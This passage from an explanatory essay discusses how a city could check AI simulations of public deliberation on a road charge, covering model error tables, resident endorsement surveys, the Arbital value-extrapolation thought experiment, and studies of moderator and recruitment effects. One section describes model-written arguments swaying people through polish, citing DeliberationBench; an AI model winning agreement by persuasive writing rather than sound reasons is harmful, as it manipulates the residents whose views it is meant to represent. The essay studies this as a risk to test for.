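| GPT-6-luna | +12.5 | −14.2 | −26.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −13.8 | −10.1 | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | −28.3 | −28.6 | −0.3 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | −5.6 | −22.3 | −16.7 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | +32.0 | −16.2 | −48.2 |

The correction almost eliminates DeepSeek's error but triples Qwen's. Across the six models, the average error falls only from 17.7 points to 16.8. Without the panel's final survey, an observer could not tell which models the correction had helped.

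### Asking people to judge the result

People can often recognise a good argument that they would not have thought of themselves. The city could therefore show residents the reasons and conclusion from the idealised deliberation and ask whether they endorse them.

Some evidence suggests that people would be open to this. In a 2022 project for the AI Safety Camp research programme, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 online workers in the United States on seven ways to settle moral disagreements, including democracy, debate between experts and long reflection. In one scenario, a future society of extremely intelligent, well-educated and well-meaning people used these methods and reached the opposite of the respondent's view on abortion. On average, respondents still agreed that six of the seven methods would produce good policy.

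However, most respondents also expected these methods to favour their own views, and Hobbhahn and Landgrebe note that people tend to choose positive answers in surveys. Also, if residents would accept whatever a good process concluded, their acceptance can't show whether the simulation carried out that process correctly.

Another objection is that persuasive text can win people over to a conclusion they would not have reached alone. In the *DeliberationBench* experiment, people discussed policy with a model for ten minutes on average, and 44% said afterwards that it had changed their views. Residents who endorse the road charge after reading model A's reasons may be responding to how well it writes.

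The city can test for this by having model A write an equally polished case against the charge and giving each resident one of the two cases at random. If 70% of those who read the case for the charge endorse the charge, and 64% of those who read the case against it reject the charge, then at least 34% of residents would agree with whichever case they were given (70 + 64 − 100). A better test would show residents both cases, let them discuss the question without knowing the simulated conclusion, and survey them again some weeks later, but that would be close to holding a real deliberation.

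A group's rejection of the result is ambiguous too. Arbital describes a thought experiment in which ancient Greeks build a machine to extrapolate their values, then recoil from the result because it contains no glorious deaths in battle. Their horror might show only that they had not done the reflection that the machine simulated. If they kept adjusting the machine until they liked the answer, they would end up with the values they started with. But if they refused to look at the result, they might miss a fault that would destroy their world.

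One compromise proposed on Arbital is to let a single person see the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop". If the answer is "stop", the programmers learn nothing else. This could prevent an obvious disaster without giving the programmers a chance to rewrite the conclusion. It is much weaker as a test of accuracy, because the same person might find many different conclusions acceptable.

### How design shapes a real group's conclusion

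Even at the levels people do reach, a real group's conclusion depends partly on how the organisers run it. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013), 107 students who did not know they were in an experiment discussed their course requirements in groups of about five before a binding vote. With neutral moderators, 83% voted for three short papers over one short paper and a final paper. Support for the three short papers was about 14 points higher when moderators argued for them, and support for the alternative was 20.5 points higher when moderators argued for it. Both effects are larger than the 10-point shared skew in the invented city.

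In São Tomé and Príncipe, organisers randomly assigned discussion leaders to meetings in a national deliberation. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, found that differences between leaders often accounted for more than a third of the variation in the meetings' outcomes. The leaders also reported those outcomes, so they may have influenced the record more than they influenced participants' private opinions.

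Moderators don't always have this much influence. DRG Links' *On deliberative decision-making and disputed elections* summarises a study in which a random subset of Tanzanians deliberated about how to spend revenue from natural gas. Information alone did not change policy opinions, but information with deliberation increased support for spending the money on social services. The facilitators' views did not cause this increase.

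Recruitment can matter as much as moderation. Suppose 60% of the city's residents drive to work, but only 45% of the assembly's members do. If 30% of drivers and 70% of other residents would support the charge after deliberating, 52% of the assembly will end up supporting it, compared with 46% of a representative one. The organisers can correct for driving because they know who drives, but they may not know how else people who give up a weekend to discuss traffic differ from those who decline.

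A flawed briefing is harder to detect by comparing people with agents, because the city gives both groups the same briefing to keep the comparison fair. If the briefing leaves out the cost to night-shift workers, both groups may support the charge too strongly, and the simulation would then match the assembly. That would be a fair result for a simulation meant to imitate the assembly, but an idealised deliberation is supposed to take the omitted cost into account.

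The city could also use this dependence on design to test the simulation. It could convene several assemblies, assign their moderators at random and give them different balanced briefings, then make the same changes in the simulation. If a moderator who favours the charge moved the real groups by 14 points and the simulated groups by none, the city would find a fault that it could have missed if it had only checked whether the final percentages matched.
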